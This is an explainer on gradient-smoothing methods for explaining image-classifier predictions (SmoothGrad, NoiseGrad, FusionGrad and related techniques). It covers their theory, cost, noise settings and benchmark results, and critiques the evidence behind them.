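The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 on the boundary and 0.0099 where the network is 99% confident, so a sample on the boundary counts about 25 times as much as one classified with 99% confidence. The gradient of the raw score lacks this factor, and there is no particular reason for either score to be steep at the boundary, where the two are equal. The networks that Bykov and colleagues trained on the digits end in a linear layer, so their outputs are raw scores, which makes the steepness argument less convincing for their own experiments.

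*Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) offers some outside support for smoothing with input noise. It argues that a faithful explanation of a classification should point perpendicular to the nearest decision boundary, in the direction that changes the class soonest. In a ReLU network, the plain gradient can miss this direction because it describes only the small linear region around the input, and the nearest boundary may lie in another region. For a one-layer network, the paper shows that smoothing with input noise brings the gradient at the input closer to the gradient at the nearest boundary point, and that more noise brings them closer still.

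So a smoothed map does carry information about the nearby boundary, but this is because the smoothed gradient changes slowly everywhere and is therefore similar at any two neighbouring points. The theorem covers only input noise and doesn't show that samples near the boundary contribute most. A direct test would leave out the samples nearest to the boundary and check whether the maps get worse. Bykov and colleagues report no such test and call the idea a hypothesis.

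### The Bayesian reading

Bykov and colleagues also give NoiseGrad a statistical interpretation. Ordinary training produces a single set of weights, roughly the most probable one given the training data $D$. Bayesian learning instead gives every possible set of weights a probability, the posterior:

$$p(W \mid D) \propto p(D \mid W)\,p(W)$$

Here $p(W)$ is how plausible the weights seemed before training, and $p(D \mid W)$ measures how well they fit the data. Networks drawn from the posterior all fit the data reasonably well but may reach their predictions in different ways. Averaging their explanations should show what they have in common. In *Shining a light into the black box of AI systems*, an account by the researchers' institute, BIFOLD, Bykov describes the perturbed networks as "many, slightly shifted decision strategies".

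NoiseGrad is meant to sample from the tempered posterior, a wider version of the posterior that is proportional to $p(W \mid D)^{1/T}$, with a temperature $T$ above 1. If the posterior were a bell curve, a temperature of 4 would double its width. Bykov and colleagues want the temperature high enough that some sampled networks have decision boundaries close to the input. This connects the Bayesian interpretation to the boundary hypothesis.

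Sampling from the posterior of a large network takes a great deal of computation, so Bykov and colleagues use the random factors as a crude substitute. Real posteriors are narrow for weights that the data determine closely and wide for weights that hardly affect the fit. NoiseGrad scales the noise to the size of each weight, without using the data. A weight of 1 gets noise of 0.2, a weight of 0.01 gets noise of 0.002, and a weight of exactly zero gets none. The factors are also independent, although in a real posterior a change in one weight can compensate for a change in another. Bykov and colleagues leave different noise levels for different layers to future work.

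Multiplicative noise has one advantage over additive noise. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten doesn't change any prediction. Multiplicative noise has the same effect on the original and rescaled networks, but additive noise of a fixed size does not. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) avoids part of this problem by adding noise to only one chosen layer. It starts with several separately trained networks and makes noisy variants of each, aiming to get similar explanations from models that perform equally well without training many of them.

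Bykov and colleagues compared their stand-in with three more careful methods:

- *Diagonal Laplace approximation* fits a bell curve around the trained weights. Its width for each weight depends on how sharply the fit to the data worsens when that weight changes.
- *KFAC Laplace approximation* does the same but keeps some of the dependence between weights in the same layer.
- *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* simulates a particle moving through the space of weights and records its positions, which in the long run follow the posterior itself. It is usually far too slow for large networks.

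They compared NoiseGrad with all three on a regression problem with one input and 250 training points, using a network with two layers of ten units. They drew 1,000 networks by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and set the noise in the other methods so that the test errors were about equal. They judged NoiseGrad similar to the others but less precise, based on the plotted uncertainty bands.

The second comparison was closer to practice. They trained a ResNet-18, a residual network with 18 layers, to classify everyday photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012. They set NoiseGrad's $\sigma$ to 0.1 and adjusted both Laplace approximations until the networks sampled by each method performed about equally well on average. The maps looked almost the same, and their scores for locating the object were comparable.

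Noise that ignores the data takes less compute than noise fitted to the data. If both give the same maps, the averaging probably matters more than the posterior, so the result does little to support the Bayesian interpretation. Similarly, the shape of the noise distribution in SmoothGrad made less difference than the presence of noise.

Evidence also suggests that averaging over a better posterior does not necessarily help. Bykov, Höhne and colleagues tested this on 10,000 digits pasted onto photographs, using layer-wise relevance propagation and 100 sampled networks per image. They measured how often a pixel on the digit ranked above a pixel in the background. Random maps score 0.50 on this measure. Averaging lowered the score from 0.535 for a single network to 0.503 with Laplace samples and 0.512 with dropout, which creates variants of a network by switching off random units. The share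 of positive relevance that lay on the digit hardly changed in either case. These results count against the idea that averaging over plausible networks improves every explanation, but not directly against NoiseGrad, because relevance propagation may have less visual noise to remove than plain gradients do.

The same researchers also tried replacing the average of the maps with the 95th percentile of each pixel's values, which highlights pixels that at least a few networks relied on. This raised the Laplace score to 0.863 but lowered the share of positive relevance on the digit from 0.846 to 0.700. The 5th percentile highlights only pixels that nearly all the networks relied on. NoiseGrad users can compute such percentiles with almost no extra computation if they store the $M$ maps instead of a running total.

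### Explaining a class instead of an image

NoiseGrad can also modify global explanations, which describe what a network has learned in general and not why it classified one image as it did. A common technique is activation maximization. It starts from an arbitrary image and changes it step by step to increase the output of a chosen unit, such as the one for "pug". The final image should show what the unit responds to. With NoiseGrad, the optimizer increases the unit's average output over the perturbed networks:

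$$\bar{g}(x) = \frac{g(x;\, W \odot \eta_1) + \dots + g(x;\, W \odot \eta_M)}{M}, \qquad x \in \mathcal{C}$$

Here $g$ is the output of the unit, and $\mathcal{C}$ is a restricted set of images. The restriction is necessary because an unrestricted optimizer tends to find patterns that activate the unit but mean nothing to a person. Averaging may also help avoid such patterns, since a pattern that depends on the exact weights should lose its effect when the weights change.

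The evidence for an improvement is purely visual. Bykov and colleagues made such images for a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and found the NoiseGrad versions more vivid and easier to recognise, even after few optimisation steps. Höhne, a member of the team, writes in BIFOLD's account that NoiseGrad "significantly" improves the pictures of a pug and a Persian cat, also judging by eye. The researchers neither asked other people to identify the images nor measured how strongly the original network responds to them. A more recognisable image does not necessarily show more accurately what the original network responds to, because NoiseGrad optimises the image for the average of the noisy networks.

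### Running cost

NoiseGrad needs as many gradient maps as SmoothGrad for the same number of samples, but far more random numbers. Let $E$ be the time for one explanation, $F$ the time to draw and apply one random number, $D$ the number of input features and $P$ the number of weights. For $N$ samples the running times are

$$\text{SmoothGrad: } N(E + DF), \qquad \text{NoiseGrad: } N(E + PF)$$

A ResNet-18 has about 11.7 million weights, so for a 224 by 224 colour image, NoiseGrad draws nearly 80 times as many random numbers as SmoothGrad. With 100 samples on a graphics processor (GPU), Bykov and colleagues found NoiseGrad about 7.5 times slower than SmoothGrad for plain gradients and twice as slow for Integrated Gradients. Based on the figure for plain gradients, perturbing the weights once took about 6.5 times as long as computing one gradient. The gap is smaller for Integrated Gradients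 because each explanation takes longer to compute, so the noise is a smaller part of the total time. On an ordinary processor (CPU), the two methods took about the same time because computing the explanations was so slow.

When there are many images to explain, the program can avoid most of the extra computation by perturbing the network once, computing the maps of all the images, and only then drawing new factors. For 1,000 images and 100 networks, this takes 100 rounds of weight noise instead of 100,000. However, all the maps then share the same random errors, so a speck caused by an unlucky draw can appear in many of them and look like a pattern the network has learned.

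## How to compute FusionGrad and what it adds

FusionGrad uses both kinds of noise at once. It creates several noisy networks, as NoiseGrad does, and computes each one's gradients at several noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does. Bykov and colleagues proposed it in the same paper as NoiseGrad. To explain the score for class $c$:

1. Save a copy of the network's weights. Choose an input noise level $\sigma_x$, a weight noise level $\sigma_W$, a number of networks $M$ and a number of input copies $n$.
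2. Perturb the saved weights as in NoiseGrad, with noise level $\sigma_W$.
3. With these weights in place, make $n$ noisy copies of the input and compute the gradient map of $S_c$ at each.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for $M$ networks, average all $M \times n$ maps, and put the saved weights back.

$$\hat{M}^{\mathrm{FG}}_c(x) = \frac{1}{Mn}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla_x S_c(x + \varepsilon_{ij};\, W \odot \eta_i)$$

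In pseudocode:

```
FusionGrad(x, c, network, sigma_x, sigma_W, M, n):
    saved = copy of all weights and biases of network
    total = array of zeros, same shape as x
    repeat M times:
        for each array W in saved:
            factor = normal(mean 1, std sigma_W, same shape as W)
            set the matching array in network to W * factor
        repeat n times:
            noise = normal(mean 0, std sigma_x, same shape as x)
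            total = total + gradient of S_c at (x + noise)
    set all weights and biases of network back to saved
    return total / (M * n)
```

Bykov and colleagues found that 10 noisy networks and 10 noisy copies of the input for each were sufficient. This requires 100 gradient computations but only 10 rounds of weight noise. If each round takes about as long as computing 6.5 gradients, as in the ResNet-18 timings, FusionGrad takes about as long as computing 165 gradients, compared with 750 for NoiseGrad with 100 networks.

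Reusing each network for several copies saves time but leaves more sampling error. For each pixel, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{V_W}{M} + \frac{V_x}{Mn}$$

where $V_W$ is the variance between networks once the input noise has averaged out, and $V_x$ is the variance between copies within one network. Extra copies shrink only the second term. If the networks differ a lot, 20 networks with 5 copies each give a steadier map than 10 with 10, for the same 100 gradients and 10 more rounds of weight noise. The formula in the NoiseGrad paper uses the same $n$ noisy inputs for every network. Drawing fresh ones, as above, is slightly better, because an unlucky set of copies then affects only one network's maps.

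The surrogate is the score averaged over both kinds of noise:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\eta,\varepsilon}\left[S_c(x+\varepsilon;\, W \odot \eta)\right]$$

Zhou and colleagues derive FusionGrad from their general smoothing theorem by using one smoothing function for the input and another for the weights. FusionGrad reduces to SmoothGrad when $\sigma_W$ is zero and to NoiseGrad when $\sigma_x$ is zero.

### One unit with both kinds of noise

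Bykov and colleagues recommend halving both noise levels, so that the input and the weights contribute equally. In the one-unit example, $\mathrm{relu}(wx - b)$ with $w = b = 1$, this means noise of 0.1 on the input, the weight and the bias instead of 0.2. At $x = 1.05$ the unit is active when $\eta_1(1.05 + \varepsilon)$ exceeds $\eta_2$. For a fixed $\eta_1$, the remaining noise is normal, so the expected slope is

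$$\mathbb{E}\left[\eta_1\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.05\,\eta_1 - 1}{0.1\sqrt{1+\eta_1^2}}\right)\right] \approx 0.628$$

Numerical integration over $\eta_1$ gives this value and the others in the last column:

| Input $x$ | Plain slope | Input noise 0.2 | Weight noise 0.2 | Both at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.401 | 0.482 | 0.399 |
| 1.05 | 1 | 0.599 | 0.625 | 0.628 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 1.000 |

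At $x = 1.05$ FusionGrad gives almost the same slope as NoiseGrad, but it smooths the corner less than SmoothGrad or NoiseGrad. Between 0.95 and 1.05 its slope rises by 0.23, compared with 0.20 for SmoothGrad and 0.14 for NoiseGrad. It smooths less because halving both noise levels leaves less noise in total. Independent noises partly cancel, so their variances add rather than their standard deviations. Dividing both levels by $\sqrt{2}$ instead would put the total noise between those of SmoothGrad and NoiseGrad.

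FusionGrad does smooth the unit without a bias, which NoiseGrad could not. At $x = 0.05$ it returns 0.69 instead of 1, because it also adds noise to the input.

Results for a single unit don't establish which method gives better maps for a whole network, where noise in early layers reaches later units along many paths. They do show that combining the two kinds of noise doesn't automatically make a map more robust. If FusionGrad is more robust in practice, the reason must be the network's depth or the number of samples.

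### The benchmark on digits

The main test in the NoiseGrad paper uses 256 images of MNIST digits pasted onto random CIFAR-10 photographs, a ResNet-9 classifier, and the absolute values of the gradients. It has four measures:

- *Localization* is the share of the top-ranked pixels that fall inside a square around the digit. The square covers a quarter of the image, so a random map scores 0.25.
- *Faithfulness* is the correlation between the importance of a random set of pixels and the change in the score when those pixels turn black.
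- *Max-sensitivity* is the largest change in the map over ten slightly altered inputs. Lower is better.
- *Sparseness* is the Gini index of the map, which is 0 if all pixels are equally important and close to 1 if a few pixels hold nearly all the importance.

These are the means and standard deviations over the images:

| Method | Localization | Faithfulness | Max-sensitivity | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
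| Plain gradient | 0.73 ± 0.05 | 0.341 ± 0.155 | 0.076 ± 0.027 | 0.627 ± 0.048 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.83 ± 0.05 | 0.347 ± 0.160 | 0.059 ± 0.024 | 0.531 ± 0.064 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.83 ± 0.04 | 0.364 ± 0.154 | 0.022 ± 0.008 | 0.579 ± 0.053 |
| FusionGrad | 0.84 ± 0.04 | 0.370 ± 0.147 | 0.015 ± 0.006 | 0.572 ± 0.053 |

Bykov and colleagues conclude that FusionGrad is "significantly better than either method alone". This is wrong for sparseness, where NoiseGrad scores higher. The size of FusionGrad's advantage varies widely across the other measures.

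FusionGrad is much more robust than the plain gradient, cutting max-sensitivity to a fifth of the plain gradient's value. Most of that reduction comes from the weight noise, since NoiseGrad alone cuts it to below a third. FusionGrad also localizes clearly better than the plain gradient, but SmoothGrad already achieves most of that improvement. FusionGrad puts about four more of the 256 top-ranked pixels inside the square than SmoothGrad does.

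The faithfulness gain over the plain gradient is 0.028, less than a fifth of the standard deviation between images. Bykov and colleagues used a paired test, which compares the methods image by image and can therefore detect a small but consistent advantage. But an advantage this small, even if consistent, is of little use to someone reading a map.

All the noise methods make the map less sparse. Bykov and colleagues accept this as natural for any perturbation, and argue that being the sparsest doesn't make the plain gradient the best choice overall. That is reasonable here, because the plain gradient scores worst on every other measure, but the loss of sparsity still matters to users who need a map with a few clear pixels.

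The robustness scores may also depend on how many maps each method averages, as well as on the kind of noise. A noise method draws new noise for every altered input, so some of the measured change is sampling error, which shrinks as more maps are averaged. If the benchmark used the recommended 10 samples per kind of noise, FusionGrad averaged 100 maps while SmoothGrad and NoiseGrad averaged 10. More samples would have given the other two methods the same advantage. This difference could explain FusionGrad's small lead over NoiseGrad, but not NoiseGrad's lead over SmoothGrad, since those two would have averaged the same number of maps.

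The scale of the maps could also affect the max-sensitivity scores. The paper's formula measures the absolute change in a map without dividing by the map's magnitude. Averaging signed gradients tends to shrink them, so unless the maps are first put on a common scale, a method can score better just because its maps have smaller values.

The test is hard to reproduce exactly because the paper gives two rules for setting FusionGrad's noise, and they can lead to quite different amounts of weight noise. The rule in the main text is to halve the noise levels chosen for SmoothGrad and NoiseGrad. The rule in the appendix is to fix the input noise at 10% of the input's range and raise the weight noise until the network loses about 5% of its accuracy with both kinds of noise applied.

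### Other networks and tuned noise

The researchers repeated the digit test with other architectures, this time measuring how often a pixel on the object ranks above one in the background. FusionGrad scored highest on six of eight networks and NoiseGrad on the other two, VGG16 and ResNet-50. The differences were small. On ResNet-18, the plain gradient scored 0.913, SmoothGrad 0.962, NoiseGrad 0.963 and FusionGrad 0.975. On ResNet-50, the three noise methods scored between 0.967 and 0.973.

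Another version of the paper reports somewhat different scores for five of these networks, and even the ranking of the methods changes. In that version, NoiseGrad beats FusionGrad on all three residual networks, scoring 0.967 to FusionGrad's 0.954 on ResNet-50. In both versions, adding some noise gives better localization than adding none, except on VGG16, where SmoothGrad scores slightly below the plain gradient.

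Bykov and colleagues also tried a grid of input and weight noise levels on 200 images and picked the best setting for each method. At those settings, SmoothGrad and NoiseGrad scored about the same, although NoiseGrad's scores varied less. Much of the difference between them at the recommended settings may therefore come from how the noise level was chosen rather than from whether the noise was added to the inputs or the weights.

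In the same experiment, FusionGrad did better than both SmoothGrad and NoiseGrad. However, the grid includes those two methods as the cases where one noise level is zero, so its best point cannot be worse than either. A fair comparison would choose the noise levels on one set of images and measure the scores on another.

### The results on ImageNet

Digits on random backgrounds are an artificial task, so the appendix adds 250 ImageNet photographs and a pre-trained ResNet-18. For plain-gradient maps, the same pattern appears in a more extreme form:

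| Measure | Plain gradient | FusionGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Max-sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.0275 | 0.0036 |
| Sparseness | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Faithfulness | 0.02 | 0.04 |

FusionGrad makes the maps between seven and eight times as robust by this measure, but halves their sparseness. Faithfulness doubles but stays close to zero. The test may be too weak for photographs, because it blacks out 32 pixels at a time, which is 3% of a 32 by 32 digit image but less than 0.1% of a 224 by 224 photograph. If the researchers kept that setting, the score would hardly change whichever pixels they blacked out, and a correlation with such small changes is weak evidence about any of the methods.

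As a reference point for sparseness, the absolute values of independent, normally distributed noise have a Gini index of $\sqrt{2} - 1 \approx 0.41$. The plain gradient's 0.43 is barely higher, so its sparseness could come largely from the random-looking specks that smoothing is meant to remove, and losing that kind of sparseness would matter little.

But 0.21 is much lower than the index of pure noise, so FusionGrad spread importance quite evenly over the photographs. Such a flat map is hard to get by averaging signed gradients and taking absolute values at the end, because small leftover fluctuations around zero would still have an index of about 0.41. Taking absolute values before averaging would flatten the map, since every pixel then collects positive values from every sample. Summing the absolute values of the three colours also lowers the index. If the researchers did take absolute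 values first, their maps are not gradients of the surrogate, and part of the loss of sparseness comes from the order of the calculation rather than the noise.

### FusionGrad with other base methods

FusionGrad can average the maps of other explanation methods. Bykov and colleagues tested it with Integrated Gradients and with GradientSHAP, which approximates Integrated Gradients by averaging gradients over random baselines and noisy inputs. With Integrated Gradients as the base, FusionGrad beat both SmoothGrad and the unsmoothed method on the digits. But FusionGrad often did not beat NoiseGrad. With Integrated Gradients, NoiseGrad scored slightly, but not significantly, better on robustness and faithfulness.

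So input noise probably doesn't add much once the weights are noisy. GradientSHAP in particular should gain little, because it already adds noise to the input. Someone using either base method could try NoiseGrad first and add input noise only if it improves the results.

The ImageNet results for Integrated Gradients appear to contain a copying error. The faithfulness scores and their standard deviations are identical to those in the table for the digits, although the images and the network are different. The other faithfulness scores on ImageNet lie between 0.01 and 0.04, far below the scores on the digits. The repeated figures almost certainly belong to the digits, so the paper has no usable evidence on how smoothing affects the faithfulness of Integrated Gradients on ImageNet. This weakens its claim that its methods help especially with faithfulness and localization on that dataset.

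The visual evidence is also mixed. Bykov and colleagues show a photograph of a dog in which NoiseGrad highlights the nose and eyes but SmoothGrad does not, and they describe NoiseGrad and FusionGrad maps as generally crisper. But Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) write in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation* that NoiseGrad adds considerable computation without making the pictures substantially better, and that SmoothGrad is almost the only smoothing method in wide use. Both groups were promoting their own methods, which for Zhou, Wang and colleagues was an adaptive version of SmoothGrad.

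On this evidence, the main reason to use FusionGrad is robustness, and NoiseGrad provides most of that. Neither benchmark gives a strong reason to expect FusionGrad's maps to be more faithful.

### Code, and a warning about weight noise

Quantus, a library for testing explanations that comes from the same research group, has a tutorial notebook with working FusionGrad code. It uses the double loop described above and draws fresh input noise for every network. Anyone who copies it should know about three details:

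- The function reloads the saved weights before each new draw, but not after the last one, so it leaves a noisy network behind. This can spoil a faithfulness test that runs on the same copy of the network.
- The setting for absolute values acts inside the loop, so switching it on removes the signs before averaging.
- An optional setting clips the noisy inputs to values between 0 and 1. The notebook's images are normalised and run from about −2.1 to 2.6, so clipping would destroy much of the picture. It is off by default.

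The notebook also includes an example in which FusionGrad scores far worse than the plain gradient. It explains 17 ImageNet photographs with a small MobileNet V3, using 25 noisy networks, 25 noisy copies of each photograph, and noise of 0.5 on both the input and the weights. In the stored scores, FusionGrad has an average sensitivity of 5,729, compared with 0.024 for the plain gradient, and a faithfulness of 0.0005, compared with 0.067. The notebook labels these scores "dummy" data, so they are only an illustration, but in theory we would expect a failure of this kind.

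The weight noise causes the problem, not the input noise, which at 0.5 is only about 10% of the range of the normalised images. Along a path through 18 layers, the product of random factors with a standard deviation of 0.5 has a standard deviation of about 7.4, compared with about 1 when the factors have a standard deviation of 0.2. A few networks with very large gradients can then dominate the average, and they differ each time the map is computed. Averaging 625 gradients instead of 100 helps little.

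The notebook's stored scores include the similarity between the maps for two different classes, which is 0.006 for FusionGrad and 0.806 for the plain gradient. A low similarity is normally a good sign, because it means that a map depends on the class it explains, but two maps of random noise also have a similarity close to zero.

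## How to choose the noise level and the number of samples

The noise level determines which surrogate a map explains. The number of samples affects only how closely the map approximates that surrogate's gradient, so taking more samples cannot make up for a badly chosen noise level. It therefore makes sense to choose the noise level first.

### The usual rules for the noise level

For SmoothGrad, Smilkov and colleagues recommend input noise of 10% to 20% of the input's range. They compared maps of ImageNet photographs at several noise levels by eye and judged that this much noise gave sharp maps that still followed the structure of the photograph. They found that these levels generally worked well for Inception v3, but the best level depends on the image.

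"Range" can mean the difference between the highest and lowest values in the image being explained, or the full range of possible pixel values. Bykov and colleagues' formula uses the first. A hazy photograph with pixel values between 0.3 and 0.7 would then get noise of 0.04 to 0.08, whereas the full range of 0 to 1 would give 0.1 to 0.2. For their ImageNet test, however, they list a single noise level of 0.4758, which is 10% of the full range of the normalised images.

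Researchers still apply the 2017 values to much newer networks. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, ran SmoothGrad with 10% noise and 50 samples on six ImageNet classifiers, three of them vision transformers. They revealed each image's pixels in the order each method ranked them and measured how fast the classifier's confidence rose. SmoothGrad came last of six methods on every network. But they tried temperatures from 0.001 to 1,000 for their own method and only one noise level for SmoothGrad, so the lack of tuning may explain part of the gap.

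NoiseGrad has no natural range to refer to, so Bykov and colleagues set the weight noise by its effect on accuracy. They raise $\sigma$ until the relative accuracy drop is about 5%:

$$AD(\sigma) = 1 - \frac{ACC(\sigma) - ACC(\infty)}{ACC(0) - ACC(\infty)}$$

Here $ACC(\sigma)$ is the accuracy with weight noise $\sigma$, $ACC(0)$ is the original accuracy, and $ACC(\infty)$ is the accuracy of guessing. Their ResNet-9 classified 98.5% of the test digits correctly, and guessing among ten digits succeeds 10% of the time. The target is therefore

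$$ACC(\sigma) = 0.10 + 0.95 \times (0.985 - 0.10) = 0.941$$

The user increases the weight noise until accuracy, averaged over several perturbed networks, falls to 94.1%. The average is needed because a single perturbed network may be unusually accurate by chance. For a two-class model with 90% accuracy, the target is 88%, only two points lower, because random guessing would already be right half the time. Bykov and colleagues suggest using accuracy only when the classes are about equally common.

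This rule improves on a fixed value of $\sigma$ because it accounts for how sensitive each network is to weight noise. But the evidence for it is narrow. The 5% figure comes from the tests with pasted digits, which used 200 images, so the rule is tuned for localization. The researchers did not look for the noise level that gives the most faithful maps, which might be different.

For FusionGrad, the simplest rule is to find the weight and input noise levels separately, then halve each. On ImageNet, this gave weight noise of 0.1 and input noise of about 5% of the input range. The paper's other rule starts from input noise of 10%, and no amount of weight noise can satisfy it if that input noise alone causes more than the permitted 5% accuracy drop.

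### Too little noise and too much

If the noise is too small, averaging doesn't remove the grain. In the ripple example, $x + 0.01\sin(300x)$, noise of 0.01 brought the slope at $x = 0$ close to the trend's slope of 1. With noise of 0.001, the ripple keeps 96% of its slope, so the smoothed slope is 3.87. Averaging a million copies would estimate this value more precisely but wouldn't bring it closer to 1.

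With too much noise, the map depends less on the input. For example, the unit $\mathrm{relu}(x - 1)$ has a slope of 1 at $x = 2$ and 0 at $x = 0$. SmoothGrad with noise of 0.2 gives almost exactly these slopes. With noise of 5, it gives 0.58 and 0.42, because the noisy copies of either input fall on both sides of the corner at $x = 1$ almost equally often. Sarpong and Commey describe the choice of the noise level $\sigma$ as a trade-off between locality and stability. Heavy noise also makes a photograph unlike the model's training data, and they warn that a model's behaviour on such inputs is extrapolation.

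Heavy weight noise has a similar effect, except that it alters the network itself. In Bykov and colleagues' digit examples, the maps improved up to a weight noise level of about 0.4. Beyond that, the networks could no longer predict and the maps became noisy again.

Mehrpanah and colleagues detect excessive input noise without using labels. They tracked the entropy of a ResNet-50's predictions, which is high when the network spreads its probability over many classes. Entropy should keep rising as noise obscures the image, but it rose only at first, then fell on ImageNet and levelled off on Food101, a dataset of food photographs. They suggest that the network became overconfident because the noise went beyond anything in the training data and larger input values inflated the scores. The maps looked worse once entropy stopped rising, so they set the upper limit for the noise at that point.

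### One prediction, several maps

Even between these extremes, two reasonable noise levels can rank the pixels differently. Suppose a score responds to pixel A with the ripple $0.01\sin(100x)$ and to pixel B with $0.01\sin(300x)$. The ripples are equally high, so neither pixel can change the score more than the other. The smoothed slopes at $x = 0$ are

$$A:\; 1 \times e^{-(100\sigma)^2/2} \qquad\qquad B:\; 3 \times e^{-(300\sigma)^2/2}$$

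| Input noise $\sigma$ | Pixel A | Pixel B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.003 | 0.96 | 2.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.03 |

The ranking flips at $\sigma \approx 0.0052$. Both maps are correct, but each describes how the score responds at a different scale. This is what Mehrpanah and colleagues mean when they call the noisy gradient a band-pass filter. They also show SmoothGrad maps of a ResNet-50 in which some pixels change sign as the noise increases. A user who tries several noise levels and keeps the map that looks right can therefore find support for more than one explanation of the same prediction.

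Their formal proof of such reversals is for SmoothGrad-Squared and relies on the formula that fails for a simple ripple. With squaring, pixel B would score higher than pixel A at every noise level, because B's squared slopes average at least 4.5 and A's average at most 1. But the researchers' pictures show that squared maps of real networks still change a great deal with the noise level, so squaring doesn't remove the problem.

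Mehrpanah and colleagues propose two remedies. One is a standard noise level, calculated instead of chosen by eye. They use cosine similarity to find the $\sigma$ at which the filter best matches the frequencies in the network's response. In practice, the user computes the SmoothGrad-Squared map at several noise levels, sums the values in each map, multiplies each sum by $\sigma^{5/2}$, and picks the level with the largest result. The search can cover a whole dataset, one image or one pixel.

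This calculation has the same weakness as the proof. For the ripple with a trend, the average squared slope settles at 5.5, so the product keeps growing with $\sigma$ and there is no best noise level. The researchers did find a best level on real photographs, at half the maximum noise in one example. However, they blended the image with the noise instead of adding noise to it, so the image fades as the noise grows, which may partly explain the peak.

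The other remedy, SpectralLens, avoids choosing one level by averaging squared maps over many levels, drawn uniformly between zero and the maximum. A companion map, ArgLens, shows the noise level at which each pixel scores highest. A low level suggests that the network responds to that pixel abruptly, and so less reliably. The user must still choose the maximum and how much weight each level gets, but the result depends less on a single arbitrary value.

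The remedies had mixed results when the researchers deleted pixels from ImageNet photographs in order of rank. Lower scores are better in this test. For a vision transformer, the score improved from 0.209 with the usual 10% noise to 0.170 with the calculated level and 0.149 with SpectralLens. For a ResNet-50, it worsened from 0.157 to 0.187 with the calculated level and 0.169 with SpectralLens. SpectralLens is better justified as protection against a misleading choice of noise than as a way to improve scores.

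### Noisy pixels outside the valid range

Zhou, Wang and colleagues added noise of 20% of the pixel range to 1,000 ImageNet photographs and measured how many pixel values became darker than black or brighter than white. On average 12.62% did, and every image had some. If pixel values were spread evenly between black and white, about 16% would leave the range at this noise level and 8% at half of it.

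They argue that these samples leave a residue of grain that no number of copies can remove. Their method, AdaptGrad, gives each pixel its own noise level, depending on its distance from the nearest limit. With their recommended confidence setting of 0.95, the formula is

$$\sigma_i = \frac{\min(x_i - x_{\min},\; x_{\max} - x_i)}{2.24}$$

When pixel values range from 0 to 1, a mid-grey pixel gets noise of 0.22 and a bright pixel at 0.9 gets 0.045. This cuts the expected share of invalid values from 16% to 1.4%. A pure black or white pixel gets no noise, so SmoothGrad no longer averages over that pixel's own value.

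AdaptGrad's maps were sparser. On the VGG16 network, their sparseness score was 0.561, compared with 0.533 for SmoothGrad and 0.542 for the plain gradient. But AdaptGrad also uses less noise, about 11% of the range on average if pixel values are evenly spread. Zhou, Wang and colleagues compared it with SmoothGrad at 20%, so the maps could be sparser because of the lower average noise rather than because pixels stay within the valid range. A fair test would include SmoothGrad at 11%. The researchers also did not test whether removing AdaptGrad's top-ranked pixels changes the prediction. Even when every pixel is valid, a noisy photograph is still unlike the training data.

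### How many samples

Once the user has fixed the noise, choosing $n$ is an ordinary estimation problem. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of one pixel's derivative across the noisy copies. The typical error of the average, its standard error, is

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

In the ripple example with noise of 0.01, the slopes have a variance of 4.50, so $s = 2.12$, and the value to estimate is 1.03:

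| Samples $n$ | Error as a share of $s$ | Error in the ripple example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.21 |

With 10 samples, the estimate has roughly a 6% chance of having the wrong sign. Increasing the number of samples from 10 to 50 removes more than half of the error, while going from 50 to 100 doubles the computation and removes 29% of the remaining error. Reducing the error to 5% of the true value would take about 1,700 samples.

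These diminishing returns fit what researchers have seen. Smilkov and colleagues noticed little change beyond 50 samples, Zhou, Wang and colleagues saw SmoothGrad settle at around 50 to 70, and Bykov and colleagues found 25 to 50 enough for NoiseGrad. All three groups judged by eye, whereas Mehrpanah and colleagues kept sampling until the estimate changed by less than 0.005, which took 256 samples per image on average. A picture can look stable while the ranking of its pixels is still changing, so a test that removes pixels by rank may need more samples than a figure in a paper.

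The formula does not depend on the number of pixels, but in a larger image, more derivatives are likely to have large errors by chance. If the errors are roughly normal, about 400 of the derivatives for a 224 by 224 colour photograph will be off by more than three standard errors, and these can show up as bright specks.

Taking absolute values for display also makes a derivative whose true average is zero appear with a brightness of about $0.8\,s/\sqrt{n}$, because its random error then always counts as positive. The background therefore gets darker as $n$ grows, even though the surrogate stays the same.

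### How much the settings matter in practice

In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) used 1,735 ImageNet photographs to test how explanations change with their settings. They compared two ordinary classifiers, a GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50, with "robust" versions trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to the image. For SmoothGrad, they fixed the noise at 0.15 and compared maps from 50 samples with maps from 100 to 800.

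The maps of the robust networks hardly changed, while those of the ordinary networks changed noticeably. Between 50 and 800 samples, the pixel-by-pixel difference was over five times larger for the ordinary ResNet than for the robust one. Sampling error would produce this pattern, because a robust network's gradients vary little between noisy copies, so $s$ is small and 50 samples are enough. The right number of samples therefore depends on the network. Bansal and colleagues also found that SmoothGrad is highly sensitive to the noise level, and more samples cannot fix this.

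In their most striking result, adding samples made the ordinary ResNet's map look more like the plain gradient map of a different model, the robust ResNet. In one example, the structural similarity of the two maps, which is 1 for identical images, rose from 0.52 without smoothing to 0.67 with 50 samples and 0.74 with 800. The researchers warn that removing noise could mislead users, and it could if a user took two clean maps as a sign that the networks were equally stable. But both networks classified these photographs correctly, so they may have relied on the same object. If they did, we would expect the maps to become somewhat more similar as smoothing removed grain, because grain lowers the similarity of any two maps.

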